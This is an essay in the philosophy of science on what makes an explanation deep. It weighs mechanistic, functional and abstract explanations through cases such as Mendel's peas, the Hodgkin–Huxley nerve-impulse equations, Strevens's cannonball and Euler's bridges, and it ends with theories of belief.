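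Poison is a counterexample to this definition. A poison causes the victim's death, so poison and death are not merely two parts of one observable pattern, and a theory of poisons doesn't count as superficial. Yet a theory of health that only sorted substances into poisons and medicines would be very shallow. Pober and Schwitzgebel report a revised definition from a later draft by Schwitzgebel, under which a theory of a property is superficial if readily observed facts about a thing entirely determine whether it has the property. "Determine" here means that having the property consists in those facts, not just that they are good evidence for it. Being a poison consists in harming people, and a trial can show that a substance does so without any chemistry. Being cyanide consists in having a certain structure, so although a test strip may make cyanide easy to detect, the strip's colour is only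 evidence that the substance is cyanide.

### Mendel, chromosomes and DNA

Since superficial theories can now cite causes, Pober and Schwitzgebel need another way to describe what deep theories add. They propose excess content, a notion they take from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who asked whether a new theory predicted more than the one it replaced. They apply it to the things a theory posits. A posit has minimal content if it explains only what people introduced it to explain. It has excess content if it leads to further predictions that could turn out to be false.

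Pober and Schwitzgebel's main example is the theory of inheritance. An allele is one form of a gene, such as the form for blood type A, B or O. In Mendel's theory, it was whatever is responsible for a difference in some trait. At the start of the twentieth century, biologists located genes on chromosomes, threadlike bodies in the cell nucleus, although they thought the genetic material was protein. They could then predict, for example, that offspring would often inherit genes on the same chromosome together. Later biologists discovered that the order of four chemical bases along a DNA molecule carries the genetic information. That led to many more predictions, such as how a change to one base would alter a protein. Pober and Schwitzgebel tentatively call the chromosome theory "formally deep", because it has some excess content but doesn't explain how genes have their effects, and the DNA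 theory "substantively deep", because it explains those effects.

The order seems right, but Mendel's theory had more excess content than this account suggests. Let A be a pea plant's allele for purple flowers and a its allele for white, and suppose that a plant with at least one A is purple. By Mendel's law of segregation, a cross between two hybrids, Aa and Aa, gives AA, Aa, aA and aa equally often, so three-quarters of the offspring are purple, which is the pattern Mendel wanted to explain. The same assumptions also imply that a cross between a hybrid and a white plant will give purple and white offspring in equal numbers, and that a third of the purple plants from the first cross will have only purple offspring if self-fertilised. Mendel tested predictions of both kinds, and his results agreed with them.

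Pober and Schwitzgebel could reply that these are only more facts about visible traits, and that excess content has to concern facts of a different sort. But it seems better to accept that Mendel's theory has some depth. Unlike the word "poison", it describes an arrangement, in which alleles pair, separate and recombine. Its further predictions come from that arrangement, even though it doesn't describe what alleles consist of.

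### The mechanists' demand

Philosophers called mechanists ask for more than this. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver define mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" (quoted in Levy, *What was Hodgkin and Huxley’s Achievement?*). The heart's mechanism, for example, includes its chambers and valves, the contraction of its muscle, and the order in which blood passes through it. On this view, explaining how the heart pumps blood means describing these parts and activities and how they move the blood together.

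In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver ranks models by how completely they describe a mechanism. A model with gaps is a sketch. The gaps are harmless when everyone can see them, but words such as "encode", "process" and "inhibit" can hide them. A psychologist who writes that the brain "encodes" a face may have named the problem without solving it. A complete model can still be wrong about the system. Craver calls a model "how-possibly" if it describes parts that could produce the phenomenon, and "how-actually" if it describes the parts that do produce it.

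Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, turned this demand into a test for mathematical models, including a well-known model of finger coordination. A model explains a phenomenon only if its variables plausibly correspond to the mechanism's parts, activities, properties or organisation, and the mathematical dependencies between those variables plausibly correspond to causal relations. The cosine formula for the tides fails this test because no part of the harbour corresponds to the amplitude of any one of its curves, although the curves' periods do correspond to movements of the Earth, moon and sun.

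Craver defends the demand on practical grounds. Someone who knows the mechanism behind a regularity can work out when the regularity will fail and how to change it, so a description of the mechanism answers more questions about what would happen if things were different. He cites experiments by Daniel Povinelli, in which chimpanzees used a stick to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a small trap in its floor. Only three of seven learned to push from the side that kept the peanut away from the trap. When Povinelli turned the tube over so that the trap was harmless, they still pushed from the same side. This result is weak evidence, because the habit still got them the peanut. The chimpanzees could also see all of the tube's parts, so if they lacked anything, it was an understanding of how the trap would affect the peanut.

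### Hodgkin and Huxley's equations

Mechanists often discuss a model of the nerve impulse by the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley. The inside of a resting nerve cell is typically 60 to 70 millivolts negative compared with the outside. During an impulse the voltage rises to about +35 millivolts and then falls back within a few thousandths of a second. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, traced these changes to sodium ions flowing into the cell and potassium ions flowing out. They studied a squid nerve fibre about half a millimetre wide, using an apparatus called a voltage clamp to hold the membrane at a chosen voltage while they measured the current. They separated the potassium current from the sodium current by replacing the sodium in the surrounding sea water with choline.

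Their equations for the potassium current are

Iₖ = Gn⁴(V − Vₖ)

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

Here V is the voltage across the membrane, and Vₖ is the voltage at which there is no net flow of potassium. G is the membrane's maximum potassium conductance, where conductance measures how easily the ions get through. The variable n runs from 0 to 1, rising at a rate α and falling at a rate β, both of which depend on the voltage. In one fibre n was about 0.32 at rest, so n⁴ was about 0.01 and the membrane let through very little potassium. When the clamp moved the voltage by 109 millivolts, n settled at about 0.96, so n⁴ was about 0.85.

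Hodgkin and Huxley used the fourth power of n because the potassium conductance rises after a delay but falls without one. Suppose n starts at 0 and approaches 1 with a time constant τ, so that n = 1 − e^(−t/τ). After half a time constant, n has reached 0.39, but n⁴ is only 0.024, so the conductance has hardly begun to rise. If n then falls from 1 towards 0 with the same time constant, n⁴ = e^(−4t/τ), which drops to 0.14 in half a time constant. Hodgkin and Huxley suggested that potassium might cross the membrane only where four similar particles are all in a certain position. If each particle is there with probability n, all four are there with probability n⁴. But they wrote that a fifth or sixth power might have fitted better but was not worth the extra complication.

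They used a similar expression, m³h, for sodium, where m rises quickly when the voltage does and h then slowly shuts the current off. They fitted everything to the clamp records and then calculated how a fibre would behave without the clamp. To find the speed of an impulse, they had to guess a value, solve the equations, and adjust the guess until the calculated voltage returned to rest instead of heading towards plus or minus infinity. The answer was 18.8 metres per second, and the measured speed in that fibre was 21.2. Without any refitting, the equations also gave roughly the right shape of impulse, the right threshold for starting one, and the period afterwards when the fibre can't fire again. But the equations overestimated the exchange of potassium, which Hodgkin and Huxley couldn't satisfactorily explain.

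One of their predictions depends on hidden states, as the drinks machine's behaviour does. If an experimenter holds the membrane well below its resting voltage for some time and then releases it, the fibre fires, although nothing has pushed its voltage above the resting level. In the equations, the low voltage makes n fall and h rise, and both take time to recover. So when the voltage returns to its resting level, less potassium than usual flows out and more sodium flows in. Two fibres can have the same voltage, but only the one with the unusual values of n and h will fire.

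### Did the equations explain the impulse?

Near the end of their paper, Hodgkin and Huxley warned that the success of their equations was no evidence that the equations were anything more than "an empirical description of the time-course" of the changes in conductance. In the next paragraph, they wrote that these changes in response to voltage were "a sufficient explanation" of the wide range of phenomena they had calculated.

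Craver relies on the first remark. He compares the equations with Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted where the planets would appear without describing what moves them. In *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model* he calls the model an apparent dream case for Hempel's covering-law account, because it derives features of the impulse from laws of physics and chemistry. If the model still doesn't explain the impulse, it is another counterexample to that account. He adds that the equations alone don't specify what causes what, which was also the problem with the flagpole and its shadow. Craver considers the four particles a how-possibly story. He agrees that Hodgkin and Huxley knew enough about the membrane and the ions to have a sketch of the mechanism. But he thinks biologists could explain the impulse only after they discovered ion channels, the proteins through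 which the ions pass.

Nobody knew about these proteins in 1952. According to *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, none of Hodgkin and Huxley's papers mentions ion channels. Craver quotes the biophysicist Bertil Hille, who recalled that even in the early 1970s, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word "channel" at a meeting to declare that the word had no mechanistic implications.

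Craver also quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk, who wrote that Hodgkin and Huxley could have described the conductances in look-up tables. This is partly true. They used tables for α and β, with an entry for each millivolt, to save labour. But a table of conductance against voltage would not have worked, because the conductance at a given voltage depends on earlier voltages. Without the variable n, the table would need a row for every possible history of the voltage, like the table of coins for the drinks machine.

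Levy relies on the second remark and separates two questions. Hodgkin and Huxley did not explain what makes an individual piece of the membrane let ions through, but he thinks they did explain how such events across the membrane add up to an impulse. On his reading, they assumed that the membrane contains many separate gates, each of which is open or closed, lets through one kind of ion, and opens with a probability that depends on the voltage and not on the other gates. Levy argues that the missing detail was irrelevant to their question, so leaving it out was a strength of the model.

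The mathematics of large numbers explains why such gates produce a smooth current. If N gates are each open with probability p, about Np will be open at once, and that number will typically vary by √(Np(1 − p)). With p = 0.5, 100 gates give 50 open, plus or minus 5, a variation of 10 per cent. A million gates give 500,000 open, plus or minus 500, a variation of only 0.1 per cent. In 1980 Fred Sigworth and Erwin Neher published recordings from single sodium channels in rat muscle cells. Each current switched on and off abruptly at irregular times, and the sum of several hundred of them resembled the smooth current of a whole cell. Levy points out that this confirmed that the gates are separate without showing how the proteins are built.

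Levy's historical claims are less secure than his philosophical ones. He admits that Hodgkin and Huxley never explicitly set out the picture of separate gates, and they warned that their physical interpretation was unlikely to be correct. Their calculations would also have given the same results if the conductance had varied smoothly everywhere in the membrane. But this helps his case against Craver, because the equations explain the impulse even without separate gates. The sodium conductance rises and lets in sodium, which raises the voltage, and then the potassium conductance rises and lets out potassium, which lowers the voltage again. Experimenters can change these causes one at a time, as Hodgkin and Huxley did with choline, whereas Ptolemy offered no comparable causes for his circles.

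If we apply Kaplan and Craver's mapping test to each term of the model, we reach the same divided conclusion as the two remarks. The model explained the impulse by changes in conductance, because the voltage, the ions and the conductances all corresponded to things physiologists could measure in 1952. But they could not identify anything corresponding to the variable n, so the model only described how the conductance itself changes.

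Later work on the proteins supports this. RCSB PDB's *Molecule of the Month* describes potassium channels made of four identical molecules around a central pore. Their number matches the exponent in n⁴, but they don't move from one side of the membrane to the other, as the particles did in Hodgkin and Huxley's picture. According to Levy, the channel twists open, and a ball-shaped piece of protein can close it by plugging the pore. Craver calls such partial matches fortuitous, which seems fair because Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power over the fifth or sixth for convenience.

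### Functional analysis

In 1975, the philosopher Robert Cummins described functional analysis, a kind of explanation that doesn't require knowing what a system is made of. A theorist explains what the system can do by breaking that ability down into simpler ones and showing how they combine. A recipe does this for baking a cake, and a circuit diagram does it for a radio. Cummins thought that an analysis explains more when the component abilities are much less sophisticated than the original one and different in kind.

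A system that multiplies 34 by 27 and gives 918 could be doing so in several ways. It might add up 27 copies of 34. It might use long multiplication, adding 7 × 34 = 238 to 20 × 34 = 680. Or it might work like a slide rule and add two lengths proportional to the numbers' logarithms, 1.531 and 1.431, whose sum is the logarithm of about 918. Each method breaks multiplication into simpler steps, and a person, a set of gears or a microchip could carry out any of the three methods.

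Craver objects that Cummins sometimes writes as if any sequence of steps from input to output would count as an explanation. A slide rule's steps would then explain how schoolchildren multiply. Craver notes that elsewhere Cummins insists that an analysis must end in a description of neural mechanisms. The objection is sound, but it only requires that the analysis be true of the system, and psychologists can often test that without looking at the brain. Someone who adds repeatedly should take about twice as long on 34 × 54 as on 34 × 27, while someone who uses long multiplication should take about the same time on both. Someone using long multiplication on 34 × 27 may also forget to carry the 2 when multiplying 4 by 7, and so get 218 instead of 238 and a final answer of 898. Neither of the other methods would make that answer likely. These predictions are excess content in Pober and Schwitzgebel's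 sense, since the theorist introduced the steps to explain correct answers.

Some philosophers go further than Cummins. Ross (2014) argues in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* that at least one mathematical model in neuroscience explains in a way that the mechanists' framework can't accommodate.

### Structure without materials

It is too strict to require a theory that gives structural information to identify a system's parts and describe what they consist of. That requirement would mean that Newton explained nothing about the tides, Mendel nothing about peas, and Hodgkin and Huxley nothing about the nerve impulse. It is also hard to see where an explanation could then stop, since ion channels consist of proteins and proteins of atoms. Machamer, Darden and Craver allow each field to stop at the parts it treats as basic. But then a physiologist in 1952 could have stopped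 at conductances, and the only objection to Hodgkin and Huxley would be that later scientists went further.

At the other extreme, any set of states that leads from the right inputs to the right outputs might count as structure. This is too lenient, because a theorist free to choose the states could find such a set even in Block's bucket of water. The slide rule would then be as good an account of how the schoolchild multiplies as long multiplication is.

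The defensible reading lies between these. A theory gives structural information if it divides a system's working into several states or parts and describes how they produce one another, and if researchers could check this division by finding or changing one of them separately. It need not describe what the states or parts consist of. Hodgkin and Huxley's division of the current into sodium and potassium meets this condition because of the choline experiment. Long multiplication meets it if a person who forgets to carry makes the errors it predicts. A theory of poisons doesn't meet it, because it connects swallowing the poison directly with death, with no states in between.

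Knowing the materials still adds depth, because many interventions act on them. Tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, blocks sodium channels and stops nerves from firing. A physiologist could use the 1952 equations alone to work out what happens when the sodium conductance falls to zero. But she would need to know the channel's structure to understand why tetrodotoxin blocks it, and why a small change in the channel protein protects pufferfish from their own poison.

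## Can a less detailed explanation be deeper?

Learning what a system is made of doesn't always improve an explanation. In the 1970s Hilary Putnam discussed a square peg that passes through a square hole but not a round one. Suppose the peg is 9 millimetres on a side and each hole is 10 millimetres across. The peg's diagonal is 9√2, or about 12.7 millimetres, so the peg is too wide for the round hole. A physicist could describe every atom in the peg and the board, and derive from the laws of physics that the peg never gets through. But she would need a new derivation for a steel peg, or even for another wooden one. The geometrical explanation covers all these pegs, because it needs only the two shapes and the assumption that the peg and the board are rigid.

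Most people find the geometrical explanation better. This is hard to explain if depth means a wide range of invariance or a full description of parts, because the physicist's laws hold under more interventions than any rule about pegs, and her description of the parts is more complete.

### Fodor on the special sciences

In 1974 Fodor gave a general reason to expect cases like this one. He was arguing against the view that physics will one day absorb the laws of the special sciences, meaning all the sciences except basic physics. One of his examples is Gresham's law in economics, that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and hoard the other. Stating this law in physical terms would require a physical description of money. But people have paid with shells, coins, banknotes and signatures on cheques. A description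 that covered them all would be a long list joined by "or", and no law of physics concerns the things on that list as a group.

Philosophers call such a kind multiply realisable, because physically different things can belong to it. State S2 of the drinks machine is another example, since it could be the position of a lever or a pattern of holes in a strip. Fodor agreed that every payment is a physical event governed by physical laws. He denied only that those laws classify events the way economics does. His view also explains why economic laws have exceptions. Each physical form of a payment leads by physical law to some result, but sometimes the result isn't one the economic law predicts.

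Fodor's argument shows that economists can't simply replace their terms with physical ones. It leaves open whether an economic explanation of a particular payment could be deeper than a physical one.

### Strevens's procedure

In *Depth* (2008), the philosopher Michael Strevens describes a procedure for finding the details an explanation can omit. It starts with a causal model, a set of true statements that together entail that the event being explained happened. The derivation has to follow the causal process, so deriving a flagpole's height from its shadow doesn't qualify. The theorist then deletes every statement the entailment doesn't need and makes the others as unspecific as possible while the entailment still holds. The remaining statements describe what made a difference to whether the event happened.

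Suppose a black iron cannonball with a mass of 5.2 kilograms hits a window at 40 metres per second while a church bell is ringing. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the pane breaks whenever a solid object hits it with more than 50 joules of kinetic energy. A body of mass m and speed v has kinetic energy ½mv², which here is 4,160 joules, so the window breaks.

We can delete the bell and the ball's colour, because the other statements still entail that the window broke. We can't delete the mass, since a 10-gram pellet at the same speed would have only 8 joules, but we don't need its exact value. At 40 metres per second any mass above 62.5 grams is enough, so "more than 62.5 grams" can replace "5.2 kilograms". A ball of 5.2 kilograms would break the window at any speed above about 4.4 metres per second, so we can loosen the speed instead. But we can't loosen the two statements independently,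 because a 100-gram ball at 5 metres per second meets both looser conditions and has only 1.25 joules. We have to replace them with a single statement that a solid object hit the pane with ½mv² greater than 50 joules.

Which details an explanation can leave out depends on what we want to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* points out that when a ball breaks a window, most physical details affect only how the window shatters, not whether it does. The ball's exact mass and speed may be relevant if we ask why the cracks formed one pattern rather than another.

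Strevens uses the same idea to explain why scientists put false assumptions into their models. Under Boyle's law, doubling the volume of a gas at constant temperature halves its pressure. Physicists can derive this law from a model whose molecules never collide with one another. Real molecules collide constantly, but the collisions make no difference to whether the law holds. The false assumption therefore does no harm, and it even indicates that collisions don't matter here.

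### Cohesion

The procedure needs a limit, because we could loosen the model of the window further. The statement "either a solid object hit the pane with more than 50 joules or a strong sonic boom reached it" is weaker than the statement about the object alone, and together with a rule about sonic booms, it still entails that the window broke. But there was no boom, and mentioning one doesn't improve the explanation.

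Strevens therefore requires a model to be cohesive. All the ways the model could be true must be causally similar, so that they form one continuous group in terms of fundamental physics. A review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes one test for this, which is to treat each possible course of events as a path through a space of physical states and check whether the paths lie side by side. The paths for cannonballs of slightly different mass do, but a gap separates them from the paths for sonic booms.

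Hall (2012), in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, agrees that we need such a condition and adds that it must apply to the whole process. Two launches of a projectile might differ only slightly and yet lead to quite different ways of breaking a window. In one, the projectile hits the window, while in the other it misses and breaks the glass with a sonic boom.

Hall thinks it "hopelessly optimistic" to expect fundamental physics to supply the standard of similarity. He suggests that the standard comes from our need to organise what we know, and illustrates the idea with a sequence that begins 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, 5. The sequence is baffling until we write it in rows of four and see that the columns are the odd numbers, the powers of two, the Fibonacci numbers (each the sum of the previous two) and the primes. The new arrangement adds no numbers but makes the patterns easier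 to see. On Hall's proposal, two causal processes count as similar if grouping them together helps us state informative generalisations that cover many cases. Economists and biologists could then have their own standards of similarity. A drawback is that depth would depend partly on what human beings find easy to organise.

Hall also doubts that entailment can separate a cause from a backup. Suppose Billy and Suzy both throw rocks at a bottle. Billy's rock shatters it, and Suzy's flies through the empty space a moment later. Her throw was enough to guarantee that the bottle broke, so it seems we could derive the breakage from her throw, although it explains nothing. Strevens would reply that this derivation doesn't follow the process that broke the bottle. Using a similar example with nerve cells, Hall argues that Strevens's definition of causal entailment doesn't support this reply. Hall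 would first settle which processes are similar. Billy's throw would then count as the cause because a process like those in other rock-throwing cases connects it, but not Suzy's throw, to the breakage.

Cohesion also makes trouble for the special sciences, because the things that realise Fodor's kinds are often physically very different. Ecologists, for example, use the Lotka–Volterra equations to describe a population of x prey and y predators:

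dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − my

Without predators, the prey multiply at rate a. Without prey, the predators die off at rate m. The terms containing xy represent encounters between them. Over a full cycle, the number of prey averages m/c and the number of predators a/b. Suppose a poison kills both at an extra rate k. Then m rises to m + k and a falls to a − k, so on average there will be *more* prey and fewer predators. The same explanation applies to lions and zebras as to spiders and house flies, although lions and spiders hunt in physically very different ways.

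Strevens allows ecologists to assume that predators catch prey somehow, and to explain the rest within that framework. But he thinks the explanation would be deeper if it also described how they catch it. The philosopher Angela Potochnik objects that ecologists seem content with the equations as they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Strevens some support, because we naturally want to know why very different systems behave alike. Physicists have answered that question for magnets and fluids, which behave alike near certain critical points. They use a technique called renormalisation to show that the behaviour depends on features such as symmetry and the number of dimensions, and that most other physical differences don't matter. This supports Strevens's demand for a further explanation, but it doesn't show that magnets and fluids are close neighbours in fundamental physics,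 so it is weaker support for his definition of cohesion.

The procedure is also less exact than the cannonball example suggests. Strevens allows a model to be somewhat less accurate if this makes it much more general, but the reviewers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complain that he provides no measure of accuracy or generality and no rule for trading one against the other.

### Weslake on physics and abstraction

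Weslake defends less detailed explanations without requiring cohesion. He first argues that if invariance were all there is to depth, fundamental physics would always give the deepest explanation. His example, taken from Woodward, is a gas in a cylinder with a piston. Someone pulls the piston out until the volume doubles, while a heater keeps the temperature constant. The ideal gas law implies that the pressure halves. A physicist could instead follow each of the roughly 6 × 10²³ molecules through all its collisions and add up their impacts on the walls.

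Woodward thought that this microscopic explanation left something out, namely the conditions under which the pressure would have been different. Weslake disagrees, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The fundamental laws hold under every physically possible change.
2. The physical facts settle all the others, including facts about temperature and pressure.
3. So whenever we ask what would happen at a different temperature or pressure, there is a corresponding question about molecules, and the fundamental laws answer it.
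4. Therefore an explanation from the fundamental laws covers every change that the gas law covers, and more.

Someone could avoid the conclusion by denying that physics answers all such questions, and Weslake notes that the philosopher Barry Loewer reads Fodor this way. Weslake accepts the argument but denies that invariance is the only kind of depth, and he points out that Hitchcock and Woodward never claimed it was.

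He calls the other kind abstraction, the range of possible systems to which an explanation *as a whole* applies. The fundamental laws are more general than the gas law, but the microscopic explanation also includes the exact position and momentum of every molecule, so it applies to only one initial arrangement. The gas-law explanation applies to almost every arrangement with the same volume, temperature and pressure. Weslake relies only on the fact that the gas-law explanation applies wherever the microscopic one does, and in other cases too. He doesn't try to measure abstraction.

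An opponent could make the microscopic explanation more abstract by listing every molecular arrangement that would produce the same result, joined by "or". Weslake replies that the gas law would hold whether the molecules obeyed Newtonian or quantum mechanics. The law therefore covers physically impossible gases, which the list leaves out. If a large-scale explanation had no such advantage, he would count the corresponding list as equally deep.

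One objection to this reply is that the behaviour of impossible gases has no bearing on why the pressure fell in this cylinder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar disagreement about commonsense psychology. Fodor valued commonsense psychology partly because it would apply to Martians if their minds were organised like ours. But on Hitchcock and Woodward's account, the existence of such Martians would not improve the explanation of what any human does. Strevens would probably draw the opposite conclusion to Weslake's, because he would count the gas law as less cohesive, and so less deep, if different gases really followed different mechanics.

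Weslake's view gets better support from explanations that scientists value even though they leave out the causal path. For example, the biologist Ronald Fisher explained, without tracing individual births, why many species have about as many males as females. Every offspring has one father and one mother. If 100 males and 200 females produce 600 offspring, the average male has six and the average female three. Parents who tend to have sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and males will become more common until the advantage disappears.

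But the explanation also shows what the sex ratio depends on. If a son takes parents twice the resources to raise as a daughter, natural selection leads to about half as many sons as daughters. The explanation may therefore be deep because it shows this dependence, rather than because it omits details.

### Strawberries and bridges

Jansson and Saatsi (2016), in *Explanatory Abstractions*, defend that view for abstract explanations in general. They distinguish three things people might mean by calling an explanation abstract: it holds regardless of what the system is made of, it holds regardless of what the laws of nature are, or its generalisation covers many values of the explanatory variable. They argue that only the third makes an explanation better.

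In one of their examples, a mother can't share 23 whole strawberries equally among her three children. The philosopher Marc Lange thinks that arithmetic explains her failure by showing that it was more inevitable than any law of nature could make it. Jansson and Saatsi ask us to imagine knowing that she is bound to fail with 23, but not which numbers would work. We probably wouldn't have an explanation then. If we also learn that she would succeed with 24, we have a thin explanation. If we know that she succeeds with multiples of three and no other number, we have a good one. Her failure is equally inevitable in each case, and equally independent of what strawberries are like, so neither fact can account for the improvement.

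They make the same argument about the seven bridges of Königsberg, which joined four pieces of land. No one could cross each bridge exactly once and finish where they started. The mathematician Leonhard Euler explained why. A walker needs one bridge to reach a piece of land and another to leave it, so such a walk is possible only if every piece of land has an even number of bridges. In Königsberg, one piece of land had five bridges and the others had three each.

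Christopher Pincock thinks this explanation is good because it ignores what the bridges are made of, and he notes that it would still apply if they turned to gold. Jansson and Saatsi compare Euler's result with a narrower rule that covers only the 395 ways to connect four pieces of land with at most two bridges between any pair. In these systems, a round tour is possible exactly when every piece of land has an even number of bridges, which someone could discover by trying all 395. The rule would apply to golden bridges too, but it explains less than Euler's result because it doesn't cover systems with a fifth piece of land or a third bridge between the same two pieces. It still explains something, since the townspeople could use it to work out that two new bridges in the right places would make the tour possible.

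On this view, Imbert was wrong to measure an explanation by the circumstances in which the fact it explains would *still* hold. Jansson and Saatsi allow that such information can correct a mistake, such as the belief that the failure depends on where the walk begins. But learning that the failure doesn't depend on the bridges being stone doesn't help anyone understand it better.

Jansson and Saatsi's argument is convincing about Königsberg, but it doesn't settle Weslake's question about the gas. They tie explanatory power to the range of changes an explanation covers, and by that measure the fundamental laws do best. They add that an explanation must not imply that the outcome depends on things it doesn't depend on. That rule could favour the gas law over a list of molecules, but only if there is a clear way to decide when a description is too detailed.

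### The pigeon that pecks at red

Woodward proposed a requirement of proportionality, which he illustrated with an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. A pigeon trained to peck only at red things sees a scarlet card and pecks. "Because the card was scarlet" seems too specific, since the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson card. "Because the card was coloured" is too general, since the pigeon wouldn't have pecked at a blue one. "Because the card was red" is proportional. According to Woodward, an explanation should convey when the effect would and wouldn't occur, and should not distinguish between causes when the difference doesn't affect the outcome.

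In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that this requirement can't justify the choice of "red". Interventionists accept anything that can take at least two values as a variable, so all of the following are available.

| Value at which the pigeon pecks | Value at which it doesn't |
|---|---|
| The card is scarlet | The card is cyan |
| The card is red | The card is some other colour |
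| The card is red, or the pigeon gets food, a tickle under the chin or an electric shock to the brain | None of these |

In every row, changing the cause from one value to the other changes what the pigeon does. Proportionality requires only this, so it gives no reason to prefer red to scarlet. Contrasting "scarlet" with "not scarlet" doesn't help a defender of proportionality, because the explanation then wrongly implies that the pigeon would ignore a crimson card, and we can reject it for that reason without appealing to proportionality.

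If an explanation also had to cover every way in which the effect could have come about, red would rank above scarlet, but the long list in the last row would rank above red. Franklin-Hall shows that this requirement would give strange results in ecology. If foxes have multiplied and rabbits have become scarce, an ecologist cites the foxes. Under this requirement, she should say that there were more foxes, or a flood, or hunters, or rabbit influenza, or an earthquake that buried the warrens.

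Franklin-Hall then considers whether we should prefer explanations that rely on fewer background conditions. A red card makes the pigeon peck only in good light, and food may do so only if the pigeon can smell it, so the long list relies on more conditions than "red" does. But we can write each condition into the list, as in "a red card in good light, or food that the pigeon can smell". This explanation meets all the standards perfectly, because it amounts to saying that the pigeon was in a situation in which it pecks. Franklin-Hall compares it to the joke in Molière that opium makes people sleepy because it has a sleep-inducing power.

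She concludes that interventionists must restrict which variables they allow. They could accept only "natural" properties, as David Lewis did in his theory of causes, but she suspects that philosophers would just copy the list of natural properties from the sciences. Or they could follow John Campbell and prefer variables that people can control. But then the right explanation would depend on current technology, and this preference is hard to apply in astrophysics.

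Her objection seems correct if we consider only interventions. Strevens's cohesion condition is a restriction of the kind she wants, because a red card and a tickle affect the pigeon through different causal processes. But the condition works only with a standard of similarity, and Hall and Strevens disagree about where to find one. Anyone who thinks "red" is the better explanation must already consider crimson more similar to scarlet than a tickle is, and proportionality gives no basis for that judgment.

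### When detail helps

Detail and abstraction compete when one explanation describes the same feature more precisely than another. In one of Franklin-Hall's examples, a car crashes on a bend at 50 miles an hour, and it would have crashed at any speed above 30. A driver who hears only that the car crashed because it was going 50 may think 40 would have been safe. It would be more useful to tell her that the car crashed because it was going faster than 30.

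An explanation can also add detail by describing the steps between cause and effect, as the mechanists want. A description of a car's engine helps to explain the rule that pressing the accelerator makes the car go faster, so the two don't compete.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an idea of Woodward's that can help us decide whether a detail matters. We hold the less detailed description fixed and vary the details beneath it. If the gas keeps its volume and temperature, almost any rearrangement of its molecules leaves the pressure the same, so we can omit their positions. If the driver keeps her foot on the pedal while someone cuts the fuel line, the car slows down, so the state of the fuel line matters. However, this test can't show that a description is too broad. If we hold "red card, food, tickle or shock" fixed and replace the card with food, the pigeon still pecks,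 so the description passes the test despite being too broad.

Elliott Sober argues that lower-level detail is never a real fault in an explanation, because the worst we can say is that it "explains too much". In his example, smoking causes lung cancer through particular carcinogens in the smoke, which he thinks give the deeper explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that any one carcinogen accounts for only some of the cases, whereas smoking makes a difference to most or all of them. Which explanation is better depends on the question. A health official explaining why lung cancer is so common among smokers should cite smoking, but a chemist studying why one brand of cigarette is more dangerous than another needs to know which carcinogens it contains.

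Sometimes, though, several explanations answer the same question and none is best in every respect. The ideal gas law covers helium and carbon dioxide alike. The van der Waals equation is more accurate, but it needs two constants that differ from gas to gas. An engineer working out how thick to make a carbon dioxide cylinder needs those constants, but a teacher explaining why squeezing a gas raises its pressure can leave them out.

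## Is belief a hidden state or a pattern in conduct?

Philosophers often disagree about what a belief is, whereas an engineer and a teacher agree about what a gas is, so each can use the gas law that suits their purpose. Fodor held that a belief is a symbol in the head that helps cause what a person does. Others hold that having a belief consists in acting, feeling and thinking in a certain way, whatever goes on in the head. Fodor's theory is deep and the rival theory is superficial, so comparing them is a good way to find out how valuable depth is.

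### Matching a stereotype

Dispositionalism is the view that believing something is being disposed to act and react in certain ways. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel, 2000) gives the example of Joe, who believes there is beer in his fridge. Joe is apt to say so when asked, to go to the fridge when he wants a beer, to feel surprised if he finds none, and to conclude that there is beer in the house. These dispositions form a stereotype, the cluster of features people associate with having that belief. Joe has the belief if he matches the stereotype well enough, and no single disposition is necessary or sufficient. *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (Schwitzgebel, 2022) adds that scientists may construct the stereotype instead of taking it from common sense.

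The dispositions hold only when other things are equal. A stingy Joe may deny having any beer while a thirsty guest is in the house. This doesn't count against his having the belief, because he will match the stereotype again once the guest has gone. Denying it without such a reason would count against his having the belief. Schwitzgebel doubts that any rule separates excusable departures from the stereotype from real failures to match it, but he thinks people can tell them apart by practised judgment, as they do with other generalisations that have exceptions.

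Unlike a behaviourist, Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience and inference in the stereotype. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined creatures that think about the weather but can't act on their thoughts. A behaviourist would have to say that they believe nothing. Schwitzgebel can reply that they have the right experiences and that their inability to act excuses the missing behaviour. He also doesn't try to define belief without mentioning desires or other beliefs, so he avoids the problem with defining the wish for an ice-cream cone by behaviour alone.

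Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, compares beliefs with personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her enjoy parties and talk a lot, but being an extravert consists in that pattern of enjoyment and behaviour, so someone with a very different brain could be just as extraverted. He thinks facts about belief likewise depend entirely on actual and potential behaviour and experience, and on the mental transitions that connect them. On this view, brain states and the low-level organisation of the mind matter only because they support the pattern.

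One of Schwitzgebel's arguments uses imaginary cases. Suppose a future brain scanner finds the sentence "giraffes are born six feet tall" in Andi's head, stored wherever beliefs are supposed to be. But Andi would say that newborn giraffes are about three feet tall, and she would be surprised if a zookeeper told her otherwise. Most people would deny that she believes the sentence. Schwitzgebel also imagines aliens who gladly trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum and picture the praise they will get for it at home. Most people would agree that these aliens value molybdenum more than gold, without asking what is inside them.

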